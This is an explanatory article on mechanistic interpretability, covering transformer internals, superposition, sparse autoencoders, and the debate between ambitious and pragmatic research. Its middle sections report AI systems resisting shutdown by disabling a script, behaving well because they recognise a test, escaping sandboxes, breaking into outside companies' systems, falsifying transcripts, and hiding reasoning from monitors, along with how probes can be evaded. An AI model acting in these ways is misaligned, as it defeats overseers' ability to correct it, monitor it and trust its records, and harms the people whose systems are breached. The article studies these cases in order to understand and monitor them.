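# Mechanistic interpretability and the case for automating it

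## How a language model is built and what researchers look for inside it

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a neural network computes its outputs by studying its internal parts and intervening on them. A neural network is a long calculation whose constants come from training on data. Its developers design the training, but they do not write the procedure that the trained network follows, and they almost never know what that procedure is. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review with 29 authors, defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

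Chris Olah, later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", and in 2018 began trying to explain individual neurons of an image classifier through the connections that feed them. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) made this a research programme, proposing that single neurons, and even single connections, deserve thousands of hours of study, much as cells did for early microscopists. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) extended the programme to the transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, and compared the task to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Its results covered only toy models of at most two layers. These models left out one of the two usual parts of each layer, partly because the researchers had had much less success in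 understanding that part. GPT-3, a large model of the time, had 96 complete layers. Later researchers kept the paper's way of describing a transformer.

### From the prompt to the next word

GPT-2 small is the smallest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it tends to continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used sentences of this pattern to try to trace one behaviour all the way through the model. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the pattern because the right answer is a single token and the names, places and objects are easy to vary.

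The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. This prompt has fourteen. For each token the model looks up a list of 768 numbers and adds a second list that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the running list of numbers at each token position. Twelve layers then add to it. Each layer consists of twelve attention heads followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron). If x is the list at some position, and leaving aside a rescaling step, a layer makes two updates:

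x → x + (output of head 1) + … + (output of head 12)

x → x + (output of the MLP)

No part of the model overwrites x, so a later part can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its negative. The final list is therefore the sum of the starting list and everything the heads and MLPs added, which lets a researcher ask how much a single head contributed.

Attention heads are the parts that move information between positions. The model computes its prediction from the list at the last position alone, and that list starts out containing only the entry for "to" and its place in the sentence, so information about Mary has to come from other positions. As Elhage and colleagues stressed in the 2021 framework, a head computes which positions to read from separately from what information to move. To weight the positions, it computes a "query" from the list at the last position and a "key" from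 the list at each position so far, multiplies the query with every key, and converts the results into proportions that sum to one. To get the information to move, it computes a "value" from each position's list. It then averages the values in those proportions, multiplies the average by a fixed table of numbers, and adds the result to the list at the last position. If a head puts 90% of its attention on "Mary", and its values encode which word is at a position, most of what it adds to the last position's list will be information about the word "Mary".

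The MLP transforms the information at one position at a time. It is made up of neurons, and each layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072, four times the length of the residual stream's list. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the list and passes it through a function that suppresses most negative values. The result is the neuron's activation. The neuron then multiplies its own fixed list of 768 numbers by that activation and adds the result to the residual stream.

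After the twelfth layer, the model converts the list at the last position into one score, a logit, for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, and a gap of d between two logits makes one token e^d times as probable as the other. Over 100,000 sentences of the Mary and John type, Wang and colleagues found that the logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong name by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time, but its average probability was only 49% because other tokens were also possible continuations. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* gives a lower accuracy than 99.3%, about 80%, possibly because its test was stricter. A model can rank "Mary" above "John" and still rank "the" above both.

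A language model uses two kinds of number, weights and activations. Weights are the constants learned in training. GPT-2 small has about 124 million of them, and they stay the same for every prompt. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing a given input. In the MLP, a neuron's fixed list consists of weights, and the multiplier is an activation. Changing "Mary" to "Alice" in a prompt leaves every weight the same but changes the activations from that word onwards. The mechanism lies in the weights, but Sharkey and colleagues complain that most current work describes activations and pays little attention to how the weights produce them.

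### Features, circuits and polysemantic neurons

A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own computation, that the network represents. In the Mary and John prompt, "this name has already occurred" would be a feature at the second "John". Researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in the activations, meaning a particular pattern across the list of numbers that can be present more or less strongly. The classic example comes from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen", as it would if one direction represented gender and another royalty.

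Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of a feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first, any function of the input, includes arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second, any property that people can understand, excludes whatever a protein-folding model might have discovered that chemists have not. They settled loosely on the third, a property that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to, and admitted that it was slightly circular.

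A circuit is the subset of a model's features or components, with their connections, that carries out a particular behaviour. Olah and colleagues found a small one in the image classifier InceptionV1. A neuron that detects cars takes input from features in earlier layers, and its connections make it respond to windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. Many researchers who study language models describe circuits in terms of larger parts. For example, the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for the Mary and John prompt consists of whole attention heads.

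Neurons would be the obvious units for such diagrams if each had a single function, but some are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The standard example, also from InceptionV1, fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that the field has misread such examples. Language models have comparable neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes one in an open model from Meta that responds to text about both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the Gospel writer John, and pushes the output towards "John" in both cases. Mixed inputs make circuits hard to read, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the connection between them could stand for any of 25 relationships.

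### Superposition in numbers

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Two dimensions, meaning a list of two numbers, can hold two features with no mixing at all if each feature gets a number to itself. To fit three features, A, B and C, into the same two numbers, point their directions 120 degrees apart:

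A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

Storing features means adding up the directions of those that are present. Reading one back means multiplying each number in the stored pair by the matching number in that feature's direction, then adding the two products.

| Features present | Stored pair | Read-out for A, B, C | After replacing negatives with zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
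| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only A is present, the read-outs for B and C are −0.5, even though neither is present. This false signal is called interference. Neural networks commonly use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so removes the interference in this case. ReLU does not fix the read-outs when A and B occur together, and each comes back at half strength. When all three occur at once, their directions cancel, and the stored pair is the same as if none were present.

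The arithmetic also shows when overlap reduces error, measured as the sum of squared differences between input and output. Without the ReLU, the triangle produces an error of 2 × 0.5², or 0.5, every time a single feature appears. Ignoring one of the three features altogether produces an error of 1 on a third of those occasions, an average of 0.33, so overlap is worse. With the ReLU, the triangle's error for single features drops to zero. The remaining error comes from inputs where features coincide, so it depends on how rare the features are. If each appears independently on 1% of inputs, two or more coincide on only about one in a hundred of the inputs that contain any of them.

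Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress and recover synthetic features, and found that the networks stored more features when the features were rarer. With five features of differing importance and two dimensions, a network stored only the two most important when features were common. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, in a pentagon. Larger spaces have far more room, because n dimensions allow only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need directions with less overlap. The toy networks prove that superposition can happen, though Elhage and colleagues called it very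 unclear how far their results carry over to real models. The possibility was enough to motivate sparse autoencoders, small auxiliary networks that researchers train to separate overlapping features.

In the triangle, the first of the two stored numbers changes with all three features, so a neuron holding that number would be polysemantic. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. For example, two features in two dimensions can be at right angles to each other but turned 45 degrees from the neurons. Each neuron then responds to both features, even though the two dimensions have room for both and the features don't interfere with each other. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes this as one of three ways that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition.

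### Why the field relies on intervention

Anyone can test GPT-2 small from outside. If they swap the names in a sentence or change their order, the model still nearly always favours the name that occurs only once. These tests show what the model does on the sentences tried, but different internal procedures can produce the same answers. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, using Fourier transforms. People would more likely add and carry, and researchers understood the network's method only in retrospect.

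Input-attribution methods, such as saliency maps, score each part of the input by how strongly the output depends on it. For the Mary and John prompt, a good map would probably mark "Mary" and the second "John", but it would not explain what happens in the twelve layers between the input and the output. According to Sharkey and colleagues, these methods grew out of asking why a model made one particular decision, while mechanistic work grew out of asking how a model solves a general class of problems. They distinguish both from an older line of research that builds models simple enough to understand from the start, such as small decision trees.

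A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property of the input. Suppose a probe on the residual stream at the last "to" can predict whether the sentence is about a store or a park. Information about the place has then reached that position, but the model's choice between Mary and John may not depend on it. The probe can't show whether it does, because it detects only a correlation between the activations and the place.

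To find out whether the output depends on a pattern, a researcher has to change the activation and see how the output changes. For example, they can shift the "store" pattern at that position to the "park" pattern, leave the rest of the activation unchanged and run the remaining layers. If the scores for the two names barely move, the choice between them did not depend on that pattern at that position. Neural networks suit such experiments unusually well because a researcher with access to the model can read every number in it, set any of them to any value and repeat the run, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. Most of the field's tools are variations on this method, including ablation, which removes a component's contribution, and activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value from a run on another input.

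Intervention can also show that a proposed explanation is wrong. Olah and colleagues argued that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. They studied curve detectors in InceptionV1, which are neurons that respond to curved edges at a particular angle. They set all the weights for these detectors by hand, based on their account of how the detectors work, and the handmade detectors behaved much like the trained ones.

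The results of removing an attention head depend on what value replaces its output. Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they set the output to zero, the obvious choice. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts of the network may rely on the head's usual output. They instead replaced each output with its average over sentences of the same grammatical form that contained three unrelated names. That average preserves the information that a name stands in a given place, but erases which name it is and whether it has occurred before.

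## What the research is for

A researcher can change any number inside a model, but which ones are worth changing depends on what the explanation is for. Sharkey and colleagues list several practical aims, including monitoring models for dangerous reasoning, editing them, predicting what they will do or learn, and extracting knowledge that people lack. Researchers also look for the causes of unwanted behaviour, and an older ambition is to explain a model completely. Each of these six goals has different criteria for success.

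### Six goals and their tests

According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed for a complete account of a network, one that would split it into interpretable parts and explain how those parts interact to produce behaviour. With such an account, someone could follow the Mary and John prompt, or any other, from its tokens (fourteen in this case) to the final logits and say what each step contributed. Researchers would check the account by using it to predict outputs on unfamiliar inputs and the effects of edits nobody had tried. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) suggests testing any such explanation by whether it tells you more about what the model will do than reading the prompt does.

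A complete account is appealing in large part because it would also serve the other five goals. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, recalls one version of this hope, which was to reverse engineer a model so fully that researchers could be sure it contained no deception.

One aim of the research is to detect hidden reasoning or deception with a monitor that processes activations while the model works and raises an alarm when the model plans something that its text conceals. Researchers have no list of real deceptions to check such a monitor against, so they make their own test cases. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and colleagues who did not know the goal tried to discover it. A good score on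 such tests can mislead, because a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could get a perfect score and still miss strategic deception.

To trace unwanted behaviour to its cause, a researcher has to identify something (a phrase in the prompt, some training data, an internal component) and show that changing it stops the behaviour. The DeepMind team did this for a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted being shut down, without needing to look at the model's activations. The model was solving maths problems in a computer terminal when it saw a message that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown before it had finished them all. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When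 they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

Predicting what training will do is harder, but testing a forecast is straightforward: researchers write it down, train the model and compare the result. Such a forecast should have included emergent misalignment, for example, where a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, begins to misbehave in unrelated situations. Nanda and colleagues suggest the related challenge of preventing this without changing the training data.

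Ideally, editing or steering changes a model's weights or activations in a way that alters one behaviour and leaves all others the same. Researchers can measure both the intended change and any side effects, and they should also check whether a better prompt would achieve the same result. Knowledge of mechanisms can also improve the design of new models. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts gives the example of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Their discovery led to better state space models, an alternative to the transformer.

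The last goal is to extract scientific knowledge from models. Sharkey and colleagues reason that if an AI predicts protein structures better than any tool people have designed, it probably represents something about proteins that people do not know. A finished result would be a claim about proteins, or about a disease, that scientists could test without the model. The claim could fail that test even if it came from a perfect description of the network, because what the network has learned about the world may be false.

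### An audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

The best-documented use of internal evidence in a safety check on a leading model comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) gives the figures from Anthropic's report. The company put the model through 100 scenarios built to tempt it into misaligned actions, meaning actions that go against what its developers intend. The model took none of these actions, but in over 80% of the scenarios it said it suspected a test. It might therefore have behaved well only because it thought it was being tested, and running the same test again could not show whether that was the reason.

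Lindsey's team looked for directions in the activations that might represent this suspicion. They found some of them simply by running the model on "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario" and subtracting one set of activations from the other. They then steered the model away from these directions while it worked through the test scenarios. The model mentioned tests less often, and with some of the directions it took misaligned actions again, at rates of up to 8 or 9%, though most settings gave between 0 and 5%. Steering along random directions had neither effect, which makes it unlikely that the researchers had simply damaged the model.

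The ordinary test gave a misbehaviour rate of zero. The steering experiment showed that this was partly because the model recognised the test, and gave a rough estimate of the rate without that recognition. The estimate was still no higher than the previous model's rate of about 11%. Nanda and colleagues say that Sonnet 4.5 was deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass. Anthropic's milder reading was that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. The steering results are consistent with both readings, since under either one misbehaviour should return when the model becomes less suspicious that it is being tested.

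### Complete understanding or concrete problems

Nanda and colleagues opened their argument for changing course with the example of this audit. Over the previous year, their team had replaced the goal of complete reverse engineering with what they call pragmatic interpretability. A pragmatic project starts from a problem that matters for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), such as future models recognising when they are being tested. The researcher then picks a "proxy task", a measurable version of the problem that can be studied in today's models. They try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's reasoning, steering, or training a probe, and move to more complicated ones only if those fail.

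Nanda and colleagues gave several reasons for the switch. Models had become capable enough to show the behaviours that worry safety researchers, so nobody had to study them in the abstract any more. Ambitious work, including their own, had made disappointing progress. Most existing techniques struggled with the behaviour that now matters most, that of large models acting in complex environments over long chains of reasoning. It is also easy to do research that only feels like progress. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and for the first half of that year it improved their scores without learning whether they were useful. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, sparse autoencoders did no better than the simple difference between prompts.

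Before the announcement, Nanda had already argued in the essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that superposition and the errors of the best available tools rule out very confident conclusions, even if models cannot deliberately disguise their thoughts. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview, reported Nanda's view that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead".

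In the comments under the post, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected that asking how each project will be useful steers people away from important science. He said Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans that would work within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. Nanda and colleagues partly agree with Ngo. They say that undirected research may well produce the biggest discoveries, that their own team disagrees about how much of it to do, and that some of the field should keep doing it. But they think too many researchers already do it because they enjoy it. They advise setting a time limit on exploration, ideally two weeks, and then looking for a task that shows whether the findings are useful.

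Other critics objected to the proxy tasks. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the post, objects that it never explains how a researcher would notice that a task had stopped tracking the real problem. Nanda and colleagues do warn about this and recommend regularly attacking one's own proxies, but the review asks when and how this should be done, and by whom. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) instead criticizes how projects are selected. It argues that work on a model's internals is resource-intensive, and that pragmatists judge it against less demanding methods that use only inputs and outputs. Projects therefore survive if they beat those methods on some measure, whether or not they help anyone understand the model better.

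The second complaint seems right about what the pragmatic approach selects for. This matters only if the missing understanding would eventually have been useful, and there is little evidence on that. Nanda and colleagues say they would welcome a complicated method that verifiably worked. But "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (2021) gives a reason to want a complete account of a model. It notes that people keep finding unwelcome behaviours in models years after training, and expresses the hope that reverse engineering will reveal new safety problems as well as explain known ones. Proxy tasks do not easily meet this need, because they generally require someone to have thought of the problem already. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, for example, the researchers knew which direction to look for because the model had written that it suspected it was being tested.

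Since then the ambitious side has gained some evidence. Goodfire, where Cammarata works, reports that neurons are much easier to read than most researchers had assumed. According to testingthewaters, Goodfire's researchers removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations from a model's expert layers, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. If a few readable neurons produce most of the model's output on any input, a complete account has far less to cover. Henry notes that Goodfire calls its figures preliminary and its one map of a trillion-parameter model "a hand-picked slice". Defenders of the ambitious aim also hope that AI agents will do much of the labour that made it look impractical.

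Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, doubts that the field can deliver at all. Hendrycks left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 research agenda, and in 2025 published an article with Laura Hiscott whose title calls the field a "misguided quest". Commenting on the DeepMind post, Hendrycks called the outcome entirely foreseeable and blamed the approach's long dominance partly on the community's reverence for Chris Olah. Potts thinks sceptics overlook real successes. These go back to 2013, when two researchers used a new attribution method to find a record-setting image classifier. Such examples answer the charge that interpretability never leads to anything, but most are improvements to models, and Hendrycks's interest is in safety.

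### Why written reasoning is becoming less useful to monitors

A year after DeepMind's announcement, Lindsey reported that Anthropic's priorities had also shifted substantially. The team now concentrates on research likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, though it continues basic research on how models think and generalise. Lindsey attributes the shift more to developers' needs than to disappointment. Developers need to explain misbehaviour that has already happened, anticipate how training will shape the next model, and catch problems that they can no longer rely on finding in a model's text.

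Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers often have a second model review this reasoning, along with the first model's actions, and step in if something looks wrong. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, calls a system monitorable to the extent that such monitors can catch it doing something wrong. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

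One of these properties is that models used to need written working to solve hard problems. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reports in *Has AI Learned Mental Arithmetic?* that AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without written working, and it solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. AISI also told models to keep certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but still struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words.

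AISI also asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can do. The monitor received only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, which the 45% excludes, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught almost all of the escapes that took the most complex steps. The experiments measure what models can do when instructed, and AISI gave no figure for how often models leave things out of their reasoning in ordinary use.

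The developers see the same trend in their own tests. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Reasoning that a model does not write down still has to happen somewhere in its activations, so a method that reads activations could in principle recover it. Anthropic's Jacobian lens is an attempt at such a method. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many token positions to get one fixed formula per layer for converting activations into the concepts that the model represents there. If a model worked out a country's capital on the way to another answer without writing it down, a good lens would show the capital's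 name in the middle layers. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a version that gives less weight to noisy data and recovers such intermediate steps more reliably. They ask readers to treat the result as preliminary.

None of these methods is ready to replace reading what a model writes. The Chinese news site Sina reports in *Anthropic's Interpretability Research Changes Course* (2026) that Anthropic does not consider its internal monitoring reliable enough to be the main defence, though it can pick up problems that other monitors miss. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning. Activations can also be misleading. Henry cites an experiment by Bailey and colleagues that cut the share of cases a probe caught to zero, although this required access to the probe or control over the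 model's training. A detector that misses many cases is still useful if it catches some that the others miss, and Henry and Nanda both defend internal methods as one safeguard among several.

### Investigating real incidents

The other source of demand is a series of real incidents during security tests in 2026. In an AISI exercise, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. In four other incidents, Claude models broke into outside companies' systems after a configuration error connected the models to the internet. The models had been told in the test materials that they were in a simulation with no internet access.

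Investigators find such incidents by searching text. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three of the four incidents. The company found the last one in August, in transcripts that the search had missed, and then expanded the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple filter selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, which found nothing else as serious. A search on that scale would be impractical with activations because, as Henry points out, no one can store everything that a model computes.

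Internal evidence is more useful for explaining why an incident happened once it has come to light. In his talk, Nanda imagines a developer who catches a model putting a serious security flaw into important monitoring code. The model might be scheming, or it might be confused, as Gemini was about the shutdown, and the right response depends on which. He expects that the developer won't respond properly without a rigorous case for what happened and why. Lindsey says that understanding the incidents at Anthropic often requires knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted, and that the interpretability team has put significant effort into investigating them.

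So far investigators have not always had the option. In July 2026, AI agents taking a security test at OpenAI escaped from their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to Henry, they had a message board that the agents had used and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. The agents had looked for ways to falsify those transcripts, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the ones it evaluated. OpenAI says that its usual monitor of written reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. Text might therefore have been enough to stop the incident. The investigators had only text to explain it afterwards, because METR could not run the main model involved. OpenAI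 said that its own researchers couldn't either.

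## Finding features and describing them

Describing a feature means saying what some part of a model's activations represents, precisely enough that someone else can check it. Researchers usually choose a unit, run the model over a large body of text, and record how strongly the unit activates at every token. They then collect the passages where it activates most strongly, write a description that fits them, and score the description on passages its writer did not see. Finally, they strengthen or suppress the unit and check whether the model's output changes as the description implies.

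Neurons are the easiest units to obtain, because the model already contains them. Researchers who know what to look for can instead compute a direction from examples, as Lindsey's team did for Claude's internal representation of possibly being tested. But researchers often don't know which properties to look for, and individual neurons seem to respond to too many unrelated things to interpret. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons, although the natural unit of a network's computation, are not a natural unit for human understanding. It instead used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns a new set of units from the first network's activations.

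### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes the list of activations at one token, x, and turns it into a longer list of feature activations, z. It then tries to rebuild x from z:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each row of the table W_enc computes one feature's score from x. The constants in b_enc set how high that score must be for the feature to activate, because ReLU turns negative values into zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. The rebuilt list x̂ is therefore a sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation, plus a constant list.

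Training adjusts both tables and both lists of constants over a great many tokens. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used 1.5 billion for each SAE in one set. In the classic version the quantity to minimise is

loss = Σ (x_j − x̂_j)² + λ Σ z_i

The squared differences penalise poor reconstruction, and the sum of activations, weighted by λ, penalises using many features at once. Each direction must have length one, since otherwise the SAE could halve every activation and double every direction, which would lower the activation penalty without changing the reconstruction.

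The three overlapping features A, B and C from the superposition example show what the penalty does. Their directions lie 120 degrees apart in two-dimensional space. Suppose they appear one at a time with strength 1, and λ is 0.1. One candidate dictionary contains exactly these three directions. Another contains four directions along the axes (right, left, up and down).

| Feature present | Stored pair | Loss with the triangle's directions | Loss with the axis directions |
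|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.1 × 1 = 0.100 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.100 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0.1 × 1 = 0.100 | 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.87) = 0.137 |
| C | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0.1 × 1 = 0.100 | 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.87) = 0.137 |

Both dictionaries rebuild every pair exactly, so reconstruction alone doesn't favour either. But the axis dictionary needs two active features to express B or C, so its average loss is 0.125, compared with 0.100 for the other dictionary. Training therefore favours the directions that produced the data, even though nobody supplied them.

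The penalty also makes every feature come out slightly too weak. When A is present at strength 1, the loss for an activation of z is (1 − z)² for the error plus 0.1z for the penalty, and this total is lowest at z = 0.95. Many newer designs avoid this by dropping the penalty and limiting the number of active features directly. For example, the BatchTopK SAEs that Chanin trained keep the strongest features, an average of 50 or 100 per token, and set the others to zero.

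### Dictionary size, sparsity and the usual faults

The designer has to choose how many features the dictionary holds and how many may be active at once. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes the dictionary's size as a "knob" for resolution, with a small dictionary giving a coarse view that is easier to understand and a large one showing finer distinctions. A standard SAE for one layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B has about 65,000 features for a residual stream of 2,304 numbers, or roughly 28 features per number.

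Allowing more features to be active on each token improves the reconstruction but makes the token harder to interpret. Chanin looked for the best setting in a synthetic model whose 16,384 true features are known. In most SAE designs, as the number of active features increased, they fired at the right moments more accurately up to a point and then less accurately, while the learned directions still matched the true ones well. Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers can't see where that peak is.

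Some features die, meaning that their scores are below zero for every input. ReLU then always returns zero for them, so small changes to their weights don't affect the loss, and training has no signal to revive them. Developers reset these features or add a separate loss term for them, because dead features reduce the dictionary's effective size.

Other problems affect the features that do work. In feature splitting, a concept that has one entry in a small dictionary gets several narrower entries in a larger one, such as green in prose and green in web colour codes. Splitting is not necessarily an error, but it means that the SAE doesn't give a fixed list of what the model represents. The list also varies between training runs. Paulo and Belrose, whom Chanin cites, found that only about 30% of features recur when the same SAE is retrained from a different random start.

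Feature absorption does more damage, and it happens because the loss penalizes the sum of the feature activations. If a model represents "this word begins with S" by the direction (1, 0) and "this word is *short*" by (0, 1), its vector for the word "short" is (1, 1). Two features with those directions would need activations that add up to 2 to rebuild this vector. A single feature pointing diagonally between them needs an activation of only 1.41, so the loss is lower if the feature for "short" also covers the initial S. The general S feature then fires on "sun" and "seven" but not on "short". Someone who inspects the examples on which it fires will take it for a clean S detector, because the exceptions don't appear among them.

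Matryoshka SAEs are designed to reduce absorption. They nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, and each smaller dictionary has to rebuild the activations by itself, so more specific features outside it can't fill the gaps in a general one. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared over 200 SAEs of seven designs. The Matryoshka version did slightly worse on the older measures of quality but much better at keeping different concepts apart, and this advantage grew with SAE size.

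No SAE reconstructs its input exactly, and the part it misses has no description. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) gives this as one reason to prefer the model's own neurons.

### Automated descriptions and their scores

With tens of thousands of features per layer, people cannot write the descriptions by hand. In 2023 Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of a GPT-2 model. GPT-4 first read passages that activated a neuron strongly, with the activation marked at each token, and wrote a short explanation. Then, given only that explanation and new passages, it predicted the activation at every token. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real values, so a description good enough to reproduce the neuron's behaviour would score 1 and a useless one about 0. Most descriptions scored poorly.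 Cammarata recalls that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

Human raters reached a similar conclusion about neurons that year. In Anthropic's study of a one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. The median SAE feature scored 12.

A neuron may score low on an automated test because it has no short description, because the describer missed one that exists, or because the simulator misapplied a good one. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* makes this objection to most scoring methods and adapts them to work without written descriptions. In 2024, Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce instead built a system that wrote 20 candidate descriptions for each neuron and kept the one from which a specially trained simulator could best predict the activations.

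Detection is a simpler test. A second language model reads the description and some passages and judges which of them will activate the feature. SAEBench uses a version of it, and the standard Gemma SAE scores 0.84. The most varied set of tests so far comes from Goodfire, where Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI research agents describe neurons of the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B:

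- In the detection test, a judge told passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- For simulation, the researchers removed a neuron and put back the activations that a model predicted from the description. In the range where the neuron fires strongly, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.
- A model also used the descriptions to write new text, some of which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

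None of these numbers can be compared with the 1.7% from 2023, because a correlation, a detection rate and a share of repaired damage are different scales. The 95% is also easier to reach than it sounds, because random text rarely relates to a given neuron's subject, so a judge can do well with a description that is only roughly right. Writing new text from the description is a harder test, because if the description misidentifies what the neuron responds to, the new passages won't activate it.

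### When a description fits only the strongest examples

Suppose a neuron fires on 10,000 tokens of a corpus, and the describer is given the 20 strongest cases. All 20 are about the Titanic, so it writes "the Titanic". If only 3,000 of the 10,000 tokens concern the ship, the description misses 70% of the tokens on which the neuron fires. A detection test that mixes the strongest cases with random text would still give a score near 100%, because the strongest cases all mention the ship and random text almost never does.

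The numbers are invented, but Cammarata describes a real neuron like this. It activates strongly on text about the Titanic and more weakly on text about other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Cammarata's tool also attributed some unrelated functions to the neuron. In many of those cases, the neuron was responding because the word "boat" came next, which the tool missed because it looked only at earlier text. The choice of corpus also matters. Shone and Dunlap cite earlier work in which the explanation of a neuron changed with the dataset.

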